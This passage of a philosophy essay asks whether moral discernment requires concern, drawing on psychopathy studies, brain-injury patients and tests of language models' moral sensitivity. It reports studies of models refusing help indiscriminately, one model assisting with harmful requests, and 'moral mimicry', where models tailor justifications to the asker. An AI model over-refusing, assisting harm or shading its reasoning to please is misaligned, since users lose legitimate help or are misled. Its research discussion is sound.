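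Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to exaggerate. They gave 109 prisoners a list of sixteen transgressions and told them that exactly eight were wrong regardless of the rules. Prisoners who labelled every act wrong would therefore misclassify half the list. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the list, though their IQ did.

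### Are they only repeating what others say?

Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the new version of Blair's test measures something different. Blair asked prisoners what they thought was wrong, whereas Aharoni and colleagues asked them which acts ordinary people would consider wrong. An anthropologist can answer the second question about a tribe whose morality she rejects. Aharoni and colleagues also made the task easier by telling the prisoners how many moral transgressions to look for. Levy thinks psychopathic people have learned the pattern in how others use moral words, like Hare's amoralist, who uses "wrong" in inverted commas to mean what others call wrong. If so, they don't believe that hitting is wrong, and therefore don't know it.

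Levy predicts that the prisoners would deny that some moral rules apply to them if researchers asked the right questions and the prisoners had nothing to gain by lying. His objection doesn't depend on motivational internalism, because he doesn't infer that the prisoners lack moral beliefs from their lack of moral motivation.

Two other findings give Levy's view some support. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, prisoners with higher scores on the emotional part of the checklist sorted the transgressions less well, even though total scores made no difference. Levy suggests that people who can't work out how others use the words have to rely on their own reactions, which help them less if they lack empathy. Adolescents with psychopathic traits also seem to depart from ordinary moral reasoning in more ways than adults with those traits do. *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals?*, from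 the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggests that moral reasoning may mature with age or that adults may just have become better at presenting themselves. Only the second explanation would support Levy's view.

The emotional scores are weaker evidence than they seem because an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders found the opposite pattern. Those with the greatest emotional deficits appealed to advanced moral principles more often, while those who were more impulsive or antisocial did so less often.

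Dilemmas better test whether people are repeating what they have heard, because dilemmas often have no standard answer. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal convictions, all in the Netherlands. Some dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Others involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. A separate stress test confirmed that the psychopathic offenders had unusually flat reactions. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopathic offenders.

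All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and they did not differ significantly on either kind of dilemma. Few people are taught that pushing someone is worse than flipping a switch with the same result, so if the psychopathic men drew this distinction, they probably weren't just reciting what they had been taught.

The result is less impressive as evidence that the psychopathic men know right from wrong. Each dilemma was followed by the question "Would you do it?", not whether doing it would be right, and people can answer the two questions differently. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reports such a difference. The psychopathic group was also very small, with only fourteen men. On four of the eleven dilemmas in which harming one person would help others, these men said yes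 more often than the other participants by 20 to 40 percentage points, but answers varied so much that this could have been chance. The men were not extreme cases either, since their average score was 27 and Cima and colleagues counted anyone with 26 points or more as psychopathic.

### A small difference across many studies

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld's *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2016) combined 23 small studies, with 4,376 participants in all, to see whether they had missed a real difference. The studies used either dilemmas or tests of moral reasoning in the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg, which ask people to rank reasons for and against, say, stealing a drug to save one's wife. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so differences in psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers.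 The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even 0.14 may be too high.

This is strong evidence against the popular idea that psychopathic people are morally blind. But most of the participants were students or members of the public who filled in personality questionnaires, and few of them can have resembled Blair's prisoners. Marshall and colleagues found no sign that the correlation depended on the type of sample, though they warn that they had too few studies to detect such differences reliably.

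The tests also may not measure how well people see what matters. In the dilemma studies, Marshall and colleagues counted being willing to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of deviant judgment. By this measure, a utilitarian philosopher who had thought hard about the footbridge case would have a moral deficit. Someone indifferent to both the one and the five might give the same answer. A correlation near zero therefore shows that psychopathic people give roughly the usual verdicts, but not whether they give them for the usual reasons.

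In a smaller analysis, the same authors looked at questionnaires about which considerations people find relevant when they judge something right or wrong. More psychopathic people gave less importance to whether someone was harmed, with a correlation of −0.26. They also gave less importance to fairness, purity and authority, and the difference between harm and the rest wasn't statistically reliable. This could mean that they understand less well why harm matters, or that they understand and don't care. These questionnaires can't show which.

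*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of work on dilemmas, describes a more recent study of American online workers with different levels of psychopathy. The researchers asked some of them whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. If more psychopathic people only misunderstood what society accepts, their answers should have been equally unusual on both questions. If they understood it perfectly but had different standards of their own, only their personal answers should have been unusual. The study suggests that more psychopathic people both understand society's standards less well and have different standards of their own.

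When asked what they themselves accept, some people high in psychopathy give answers that depart from the rules they know, at least when they have no reason to impress a parole board. This fits Levy's prediction fairly well. It counts against the view that psychopathic people only repeat what others say, since people who did that would have no unusual opinions of their own to report. It counts equally against the slogan that they know right from wrong and don't care, because some of them apparently find things acceptable that most people don't.

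None of these studies tested whether people low in concern can tell when their teachers have mislabelled a case, which would bear most directly on Little's claim about autonomous understanding. But one result suggests where they might need a teacher. In the three studies reported in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) asked people to judge acts that cause physical harm and acts that cause fear. Psychopathy made very little difference to judgments about physical harm, but it impaired judgments about causing fear. Parents and schools explicitly forbid hitting, but a person can frighten someone with a joke or a quiet remark, which no rule mentions. Someone who relied on learned rules could therefore be expected to do worse at judging acts that cause fear. Cardinale and Marsh point out that most earlier studies were about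 physical harm, so those studies may have missed the mistakes that a lack of concern produces.

### Looking at the eyes

Perhaps psychopathic people misjudge acts that frighten others because they don't notice the fear. Blair found that adults with psychopathy and children with similar tendencies have difficulty recognising fearful and sad expressions. In *Attention to the eyes and fear-recognition deficits in child psychopathy* (2006), Mark Dadds and his colleagues tested whether inattention to the eyes might explain this difficulty. They showed boys photographs of faces and asked which emotion each face expressed. Boys with more callous traits were worse at recognising fear when they could look wherever they liked, but the difference disappeared when the researchers told them to look at the eyes.

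Fear widens the eyes, so they carry much of the information in a frightened face. If these boys had been unable to understand what they saw, telling them where to look wouldn't have helped. So at least part of their difficulty seems to be with attention. They resemble John more than Paul, the passenger who sees the woman's discomfort but doesn't think it relevant to anything.

Dadds's team followed this up in 2008 by tracking boys' eye movements, and found that boys with more callous traits looked at the eyes less often and for less time. Gillespie and colleagues reported in 2015 that men in the general population with more psychopathic traits also looked less at the eyes of emotional faces. Both studies measured where people look without instruction, so they support the idea that callous people neglect the eyes. However, only the experiment that told participants to look at the eyes shows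 that correcting this makes a difference, and that is the finding other laboratories most need to repeat.

Research on adult offenders suggests something similar. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites experiments in which psychopathic people, like other people, startled more strongly when a threat was present, provided they were attending to it. One theory is that they have trouble shifting their attention once they are pursuing a goal. But a person can be startled by a threat to himself without caring about anyone else's fear. The paper adds that psychopathic people don't seem to use emotional information when they go on to make decisions.

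The boys' improvement counts against the strong claim that nobody can recognise fear without concern, since they presumably didn't become kinder between one set of photographs and the next. It is good evidence for Little's weaker claim that concern keeps attention on what matters. The instruction helped these boys as a checklist might help the burned-out nurse. This help was temporary, and it depended on someone else knowing that the boys should look at the eyes. In a playground, nobody gives the instruction, and the boy has to look up from what he is doing before he can recognise an expression.

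A person can also recognise fear without seeing it as a reason to stop. The researchers asked the boys only to name emotions, which bullies can do too. A more informative study would give the same instruction before a moral task, such as the judgments about causing fear that Cardinale and Marsh studied. If callous people then judged as well as anyone, their difficulty with such cases would be mainly in what they notice. If they named the fear correctly but still thought it acceptable to cause it, better attention would not be enough.

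### Losing concern in adulthood

People with psychopathy have usually been callous from an early age, so they may never have learned what moral words mean. This is much less plausible for people who cared about others for decades and changed after a brain injury. The most famous is a patient known as EVR, who had a good job and a family before surgeons operated on a tumour when he was 35. The damage was to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain above the eyes. He remained intelligent, but he lost a series of jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice. When the neurologists Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested him in 1991, he still reasoned well about social problems and moral dilemmas.

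Damasio's team had also shown disturbing pictures to patients with this kind of injury. Most people sweat slightly when they see such pictures, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity. The patients could say what the pictures showed, but their skin conductance hardly changed.

In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies uses these patients as evidence against internalism. She argues that they sincerely judge some acts right and others wrong, but that their behaviour and missing skin responses show that these judgments don't move them. If she is right, the link between moral judgment and motivation is causal, and an injury can break it. Internalists could say, as Smith does, that the link holds only for practically rational people, but Roskies thinks this makes internalism too weak to be interesting.

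She has a good answer to the objection that the patients only repeat what others call wrong. They learned moral words as everyone else does, before their injury, when they had ordinary feelings and motives. The injury left their language and general knowledge intact, so it would be strange if it had changed what they mean by "wrong" but not what they mean by "expensive" or "illegal".

The patients' lack of motivation is harder to establish. Skin conductance measures arousal, and a person can be moved to act without any. Someone may calmly set up a monthly payment to a charity because she thinks she should. The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine have argued that these patients have general difficulty making decisions in their own lives, rather than a specific lack of moral motivation. Damasio describes a patient who listed many sensible ways of dealing with a social problem and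 then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. EVR also mostly ruined his own life, which we wouldn't expect if he had simply stopped caring about other people. In this respect, he is more like the nurse who has lost interest in everything than like Stocker's politician, who has stopped caring only about strangers.

The patients' judgments may not be entirely normal either. Cima and colleagues describe two studies from 2007 in which people with this injury judged most cases as others do, but were more willing to accept repellent acts that would save more lives, such as pushing the man off the footbridge. A defender of McDowell could take this as a sign that they see some moral consideration less clearly. But the change is fairly narrow, and many philosophers would call it an improvement.

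Even if Roskies is right about internalism, McDowell can say that EVR's answers on paper don't show that he sees the situations he meets as a virtuous person would. He could read in the dilemmas whose interests were at stake. Nobody tested whether he would still notice what a virtuous person would, such as that a friend who had stopped telephoning was in trouble.

People injured as infants seem to fare worse. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered similar damage before they were sixteen months old. Both had normal intelligence, but they reasoned about moral problems at the level of children, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. Patients injured as adults usually keep the moral knowledge they had. People may therefore need this area to acquire moral understanding, but not to retain it.

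A lack of concern might be what held Anderson's patients back. But damage like theirs also makes it harder to learn from rewards and punishments of any kind, and there were only two patients. Many psychopathic offenders have also been callous since childhood. If a lack of concern explained the patients' poor reasoning, these offenders should reason about as badly, but on the whole they reason better. Perhaps a little concern, for a sister or a friend, is enough to learn from, or perhaps people can learn most of what these tests cover without any.

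## Whether language models can pick out what matters in a case

Most people with psychopathy still care about somebody, so studies of them can't show how far a learner could get with no concern at all. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may bring us closer to finding out. Developers train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then train it further to answer helpfully and behave acceptably. Tomas had only a hundred labelled cases, while a model's training text includes the word "cruel" in countless stories, quarrels and court reports, often with an explanation of what was cruel.

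We can't assume that a model has no concern, though. Philosophers disagree about whether a model could feel anything, but training gives models lasting dispositions to attend to some things and to act in some ways, and these are part of concern. Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, raises the possibility that models' moral judgments depend on internal circuits that function like emotions. If so, a model that recognises cruelty might be an unfamiliar example of seeing through caring, rather than a counterexample to the claim that seeing what matters requires caring. Before asking which it is, we need to know how well models recognise what matters.

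### Twelve stories, with and without cues

AI researchers call the ability to identify the morally relevant features of a situation moral sensitivity. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests barely measure it, because whoever wrote the test case has already picked out those features. The writer includes the details that matter, leaves out irrelevant ones such as the weather, uses morally loaded verbs like "steal" and "lie", and ends by asking the reader to choose between two actions. Readers also assume that every detail in a short story is there for a reason.

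Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on six models, which newer ones have since replaced. In the first, the models and a group of lay people read twelve vignettes from earlier studies. They listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. They preferred four of the models to the lay people at identifying features and rated the other two about the same as the lay people.

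The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking contestants from pairwise results. If one contestant's score exceeds another's by *d*, the chance that a judge prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−*d*). Lay people's answers scored 0. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33, so judges preferred its list to the human one about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used twelve new cases from an unpublished collection of everyday narratives. The researchers removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. This time three models did worse than the lay people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, meaning judges preferred its list about 41% of the time. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model were about 45% and 47%. No model did reliably worse at giving reasons for the features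 it had listed or at drawing a conclusion from them. Like John on the train, the three weaker models had a little trouble picking out what mattered, though they could reason about the features they did pick out.

However, the human answers were not typical. Four to six people answered each published vignette, and the researchers kept only the best answer, chosen partly for how persuasive it was. They selected the human answers to the new cases in the same way, but used the first answer each model gave. Losing 59% of comparisons to the best of several people doesn't show that a model is worse than an ordinary person. Professional moral philosophers, whose answers the researchers also selected, did no better than the lay people.

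It is also unclear why the models did worse on the new cases. They may have done worse because these cases lacked moral cues, or because they could not have seen them in training, as they might have seen the published ones. The researchers also used GPT-4o, one of the models tested, to rewrite the new stories.

### A thousand cases and five distractions

Twelve cases are too few to settle much, and paying people to judge thousands of answers is expensive. Using another model as the judge would assume that it already has the ability in question. To avoid both problems, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, test whether a model still identifies the same features when a case also contains morally irrelevant material, so nobody has to decide which features are correct. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people for evidence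 that models do well on cases without such material.

Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 short cases about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, in settings ranging from the family to relations with outsiders. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each case. They repeated the task with five kinds of distraction: a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story before the case, an unrelated conversation before it, or irrelevant details added to it.

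To compare the lists, the researchers used a separate program that turns text into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors **u** and **v** is the cosine of the angle between them, **u**·**v**/(|**u**||**v**|), which is 1 when they point the same way. The researchers matched each feature on one list with the most similar feature on the other, then averaged the similarity scores.

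Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. To see what a low score looks like, the researchers compared each model's answers across 500 pairs of unrelated cases. This gave floors between 0.57 and 0.69, and every model stayed well above its own. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, fell to about the floor or below under several kinds of distraction, so the measure can detect failure.

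The distractions often changed how many features a model listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content into a different number of features, but admit that their measure may be too coarse to detect a real change. This is a serious possibility, because an average can hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case. After a distraction is added, nine of them reappear with a similarity of 0.86, but the closest match to the tenth scores only 0.61. The average is still 0.835, even if the missing feature is the most important one, that the woman is about to faint.

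Kilov and colleagues also warn that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. A model would be stable if it made the same remarks about harm and fairness in every case, or if it overlooked the same person's suffering with and without the distraction.

The new results look much better than those of 2025, but the task was also different. MORPH-1K adds clutter without removing the cues, and the researchers used a dictionary of morally loaded words to favour the vignettes that expressed their moral themes most clearly. A reader can ignore a lot of clutter if the text still contains a word like "betrayed". The models may well have improved, but MORPH-1K shows only that they can pick out a morally relevant feature in a cluttered text when the wording marks it, and leaves open whether they can find one without such cues.

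Other evidence does suggest that models understand written cases well. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models' moral reasoning against detailed marking criteria written by philosophers. According to Lazar, the best models met about 60% to 70% of the criteria. He and a colleague then had models write their own criteria, and the models scored as high as 89% under the benchmark's scoring method. The models' original scores also rose when the two researchers removed ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria. Someone who can say what a good analysis of a case should mention has identified much of what matters in it, so this is better evidence than stability.

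Lazar concludes that models are better than people, including philosophers, at identifying the relevant features of written vignettes. That goes beyond what the 2025 experiment showed, since no model beat the lay people at this on the new cases. The claim is much more plausible for later models.

### What should make a difference

A sensitive judge should respond to what matters and ignore what doesn't. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, make this central to a 2026 review in the journal *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter 2026). Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want tests that vary both relevant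 and irrelevant details like these, in cases too strange for a model to have read about. Joshua May, a co-author, doesn't think current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

Irrelevant details can change what some models choose. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, mildly emotional stories before moral choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. An unpleasant story might describe a bad smell. When one option was clearly better, unpleasant stories made one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, over 30 percentage points less likely to choose it. They also made all four models tested more inclined to break moral rules than pleasant or neutral stories did. GPT-4.1, the largest of the four, was hardly affected when it judged other people's behaviour.

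MORPH-1K used stories from the same set and found that models' lists of features stayed much the same. Perhaps a distraction can change what a model chooses without changing what it identifies as relevant, which would make the model rather like Ruth. But the two studies tested different models. Shaw and colleagues also made their models choose at once, with a single letter, whereas the MORPH-1K models could reason at length first. Testing whether a distraction affects only the choice would require asking the same model for both a list and a choice under the same conditions.

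Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested the effect of details that plausibly do matter. They took dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm, then spelled out the benefits, described the suffering vividly or replaced a stranger with a relative. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The models weren't asked to list any features, so the details must have influenced their choices directly.

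It is harder to say whether the models were right to change their answers. A parent may have a special reason to smuggle medicine for a sick child, but many philosophers would deny that a rescue becomes more urgent when the same suffering is described with vivid screams rather than plainly. In a survey of 132 people, replacing a stranger with a relative had the largest effect and spelling out the benefits had the smallest. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models, so these models don't simply reproduce what moves people, at least in the twenty dilemmas that the survey covered.

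### Noticing without being asked

If a friend asked John to list everything morally relevant in the subway car, he would probably mention the woman with the bags. The request would prompt him to look for what he had missed, just as telling callous boys to look at the eyes helped them recognise fear. MORPH-1K gives every model such a request, so it tests whether a model can find what matters when told to look. Sauter and Schirmer didn't ask for a list, but they presented an obvious moral dilemma.

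*Blind Refusal*, a study that Lazar describes, came closer to testing whether models notice what matters without being prompted. The researchers asked models for help in getting around a rule. Some of the rules were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and in other cases a model would have been right to refuse. The request was for help, so a model had to recognise for itself that a rule deserved no respect. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whatever the rule was like. xAI's Grok helped in most cases, including many harmful ones. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

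But we can't infer from a refusal what a model has noticed. Lazar attributes the indiscriminate refusals to training that makes models defer to authority, and doesn't think the models are incapable of telling good rules from bad. If he is right, a model may recognise that a rule is absurd and still enforce it.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call for testing models on unfiltered streams of information instead of tidy scenarios. Lazar's group has labelled 190 clips of first-person video for which models must give a moral analysis, though most of what the camera records is morally irrelevant. He also suggests using records of the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. People would first establish that something morally important had happened, and a model would then have to find it. No writer would have selected the details for the model, but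 it would still have been told to look for trouble.

A better test would hide the moral problem in an ordinary task. Suppose a model has to turn a month of notes from a care home into a staffing plan, and the notes show that one resident's supper goes back untouched whenever a particular carer is on duty. We could see whether the model mentions this, then give a fresh copy the same notes and ask it to list anything morally relevant. If only the second copy mentions the suppers, the model can recognise the problem but doesn't raise it unasked. The notes should also contain harmless oddities, such as a resident who eats breakfast at noon, because a model that reports everything unusual hasn't picked out what matters.

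If the first copy didn't mention the suppers, it might still have noticed them and decided that they were none of its business. Researchers could look for traces of the suppers in the model's internal workings, which they couldn't do with a passenger.

### If the models succeed

Suppose a model reliably raised such problems, even in settings as unfamiliar to it as the subway would be to someone from a village. We could explain its success in at least three ways. Perhaps people don't need concern to identify what matters, and the link between seeing and caring in people is only a habit. Perhaps the model relies on the sensitivity of the people who wrote its training text. Or perhaps training has given it something that does what concern does in us.

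Either of the first two explanations could be true even if the model has no concern of its own. They differ on whether a learner could have found the pattern if no one had ever cared. Little's view is consistent with a model borrowing from writers who care, as a man who can't smell relies on the date on the milk carton.

Borrowing is plausible because of how models learn. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that simple statistical tools can identify, from a model's internal activity, which type of moral concern a passage involves, such as harm or fairness. This suggests that a model can learn moral categories from text without special moral instruction, which is some evidence against the idea that only a learner who cares could find the pattern. But the people who wrote that text had already done much of the noticing, as when a novelist chooses, out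 of many details, to mention that a child went quiet at dinner.

The same review cites evidence of "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Such a model resembles Hare's amoralist. Sauter and Schirmer's survey, however, is weak evidence against the simplest kind of borrowing, because a model that copied human reactions should respond most strongly to what people respond to most strongly. It is weak because people may write about consequences more than they act on them.

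A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts from a period when hardly anyone condemned some cruel practice, and then ask it to describe what mattered in cases of that practice. If it merely repeated the period's excuses, that would support the view that models borrow their moral judgments from the writers they are trained on. Suppose it instead described the practice as wrong, and explained that the victims suffered just as the writers themselves complained of suffering. Its idea of suffering would still come from people who had suffered, but it would not have taken the judgment from them, and Little thinks an uncaring learner couldn't supply that judgment.

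### Must a machine feel pain?

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that without sentience, no agent will ever be able to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. By sentience she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Her moral zombies would behave just as we do but feel nothing. She thinks they couldn't be moral agents, and that existing algorithms are partly like them.

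Véliz's main argument is that a robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but the person's struggle would not be a reason for the robot to help. The robot has no desire to help and no idea what aching arms feel like, so it is only carrying out an instruction. She accepts that people can sympathise with pains they haven't felt, as a man can with a woman in labour, because they know what other pains are like. But she thinks something that had never felt anything could have only a list of "values" with numbers attached, which isn't the same as valuing anything.

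She also predicts that such a system would make mistakes. If a programmer told it not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, it would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception, but other cases would need exceptions too, and the list would never be complete. Critics of autonomous weapons have similarly argued that no computational procedure can replace moral judgment.

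This prediction now looks wrong. Nobody writes a language model's moral judgments into it as a list of rules with exceptions, and models that can draw up marking criteria for moral dilemmas have no trouble with vaccination. The prediction also seems to conflict with the idea of a zombie. If a zombie could behave exactly as we do, it could also point out every ethical problem that we can, so feeling can't be necessary for that. Véliz can still say that a zombie wouldn't understand what it was pointing out, or that nothing would matter to it. She may be right, but a test of moral sensitivity couldn't show it.

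Her requirement also differs from concern, since Tomas meets it but cares about nobody else. McDowell allows that someone can understand an outlook without sharing it, but even that seemed to require some experience of minding things. If models feel nothing, they are the first real test of whether a learner can manage without that experience. Their success with written cases suggests that reading what millions of people have said about being hurt can at least partly replace having been hurt. But anyone who thinks models may have feelings will doubt that they provide such a test.

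In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) assumes that language models have no genuine moral understanding and proposes judging them by whether their behaviour reliably approximates that of a human moral agent, including how they respond to morally relevant factors. This test may be enough for deciding whether to let a model run a driverless bus, but it can't settle whether seeing what matters requires caring, because it covers only behaviour.

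Models also raise a possible objection to uncodifiability. A trained model is a very long series of arithmetical operations, which a computer carries out mechanically. If a model ever judged every case as a virtuous person would, virtue would be codifiable after all. Nothing that researchers have measured comes near this. McDowell could also retreat to the weaker claim that no one can state the rules in a form that people could understand and follow, which is all he needs for his argument against splitting the virtuous person's outlook into a perception and a desire.

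### Turning concern down

The remaining explanation is that training gives models something that works like concern. Such a model would keep track of how people are faring even during tasks that have nothing to do with their welfare, and would speak up even when doing so made the task harder. A trained habit of mentioning safety in certain kinds of conversation wouldn't be enough.

Current models' dispositions may not reach that far. In another study from Lazar's group, models chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, and the researchers checked whether improving an outcome made a model choose it more often, as it should. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence. They did better on subjects close to those their developers had probably covered in training, so Lazar suspects that a model's trained character may not extend much beyond those subjects. Such unevenness doesn't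 rule out real concern, however, since a father may really care about his own family and no one else.

Models also allow an experiment that would be unethical to perform on a nurse. Sauter and Schirmer found a pattern in models' internal activity that corresponds to how strongly context affects their choices. They used activation steering, which means strengthening or weakening such a pattern while a model is running, to make the model more or less sensitive to context. Researchers could try to find whatever internal state leads a model to help people, weaken it, and see whether the model still picked out the untouched suppers when asked.

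If the model identified moral problems as well as before but stopped acting on them, its discernment would be separable from its motivation, as a Humean would expect. If its discernment also declined, the result would fit McDowell's view better. Steering can damage a model's abilities in general, so researchers would need a control task, perhaps spotting a forged signature, as they would with the burned-out nurse. If the decline vanished when someone told the model where to look, that would suggest that the weakened state had only been directing its attention.

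Neither result would settle how human beings work, because discernment and motivation could be separate in a model even if they are inseparable in Joan. But McDowell doesn't limit his claim to human beings, so a model that kept the virtuous person's full view without being moved would be a counterexample. If he replied that the model had never had that view, he would have to say which features of the care home it had missed.
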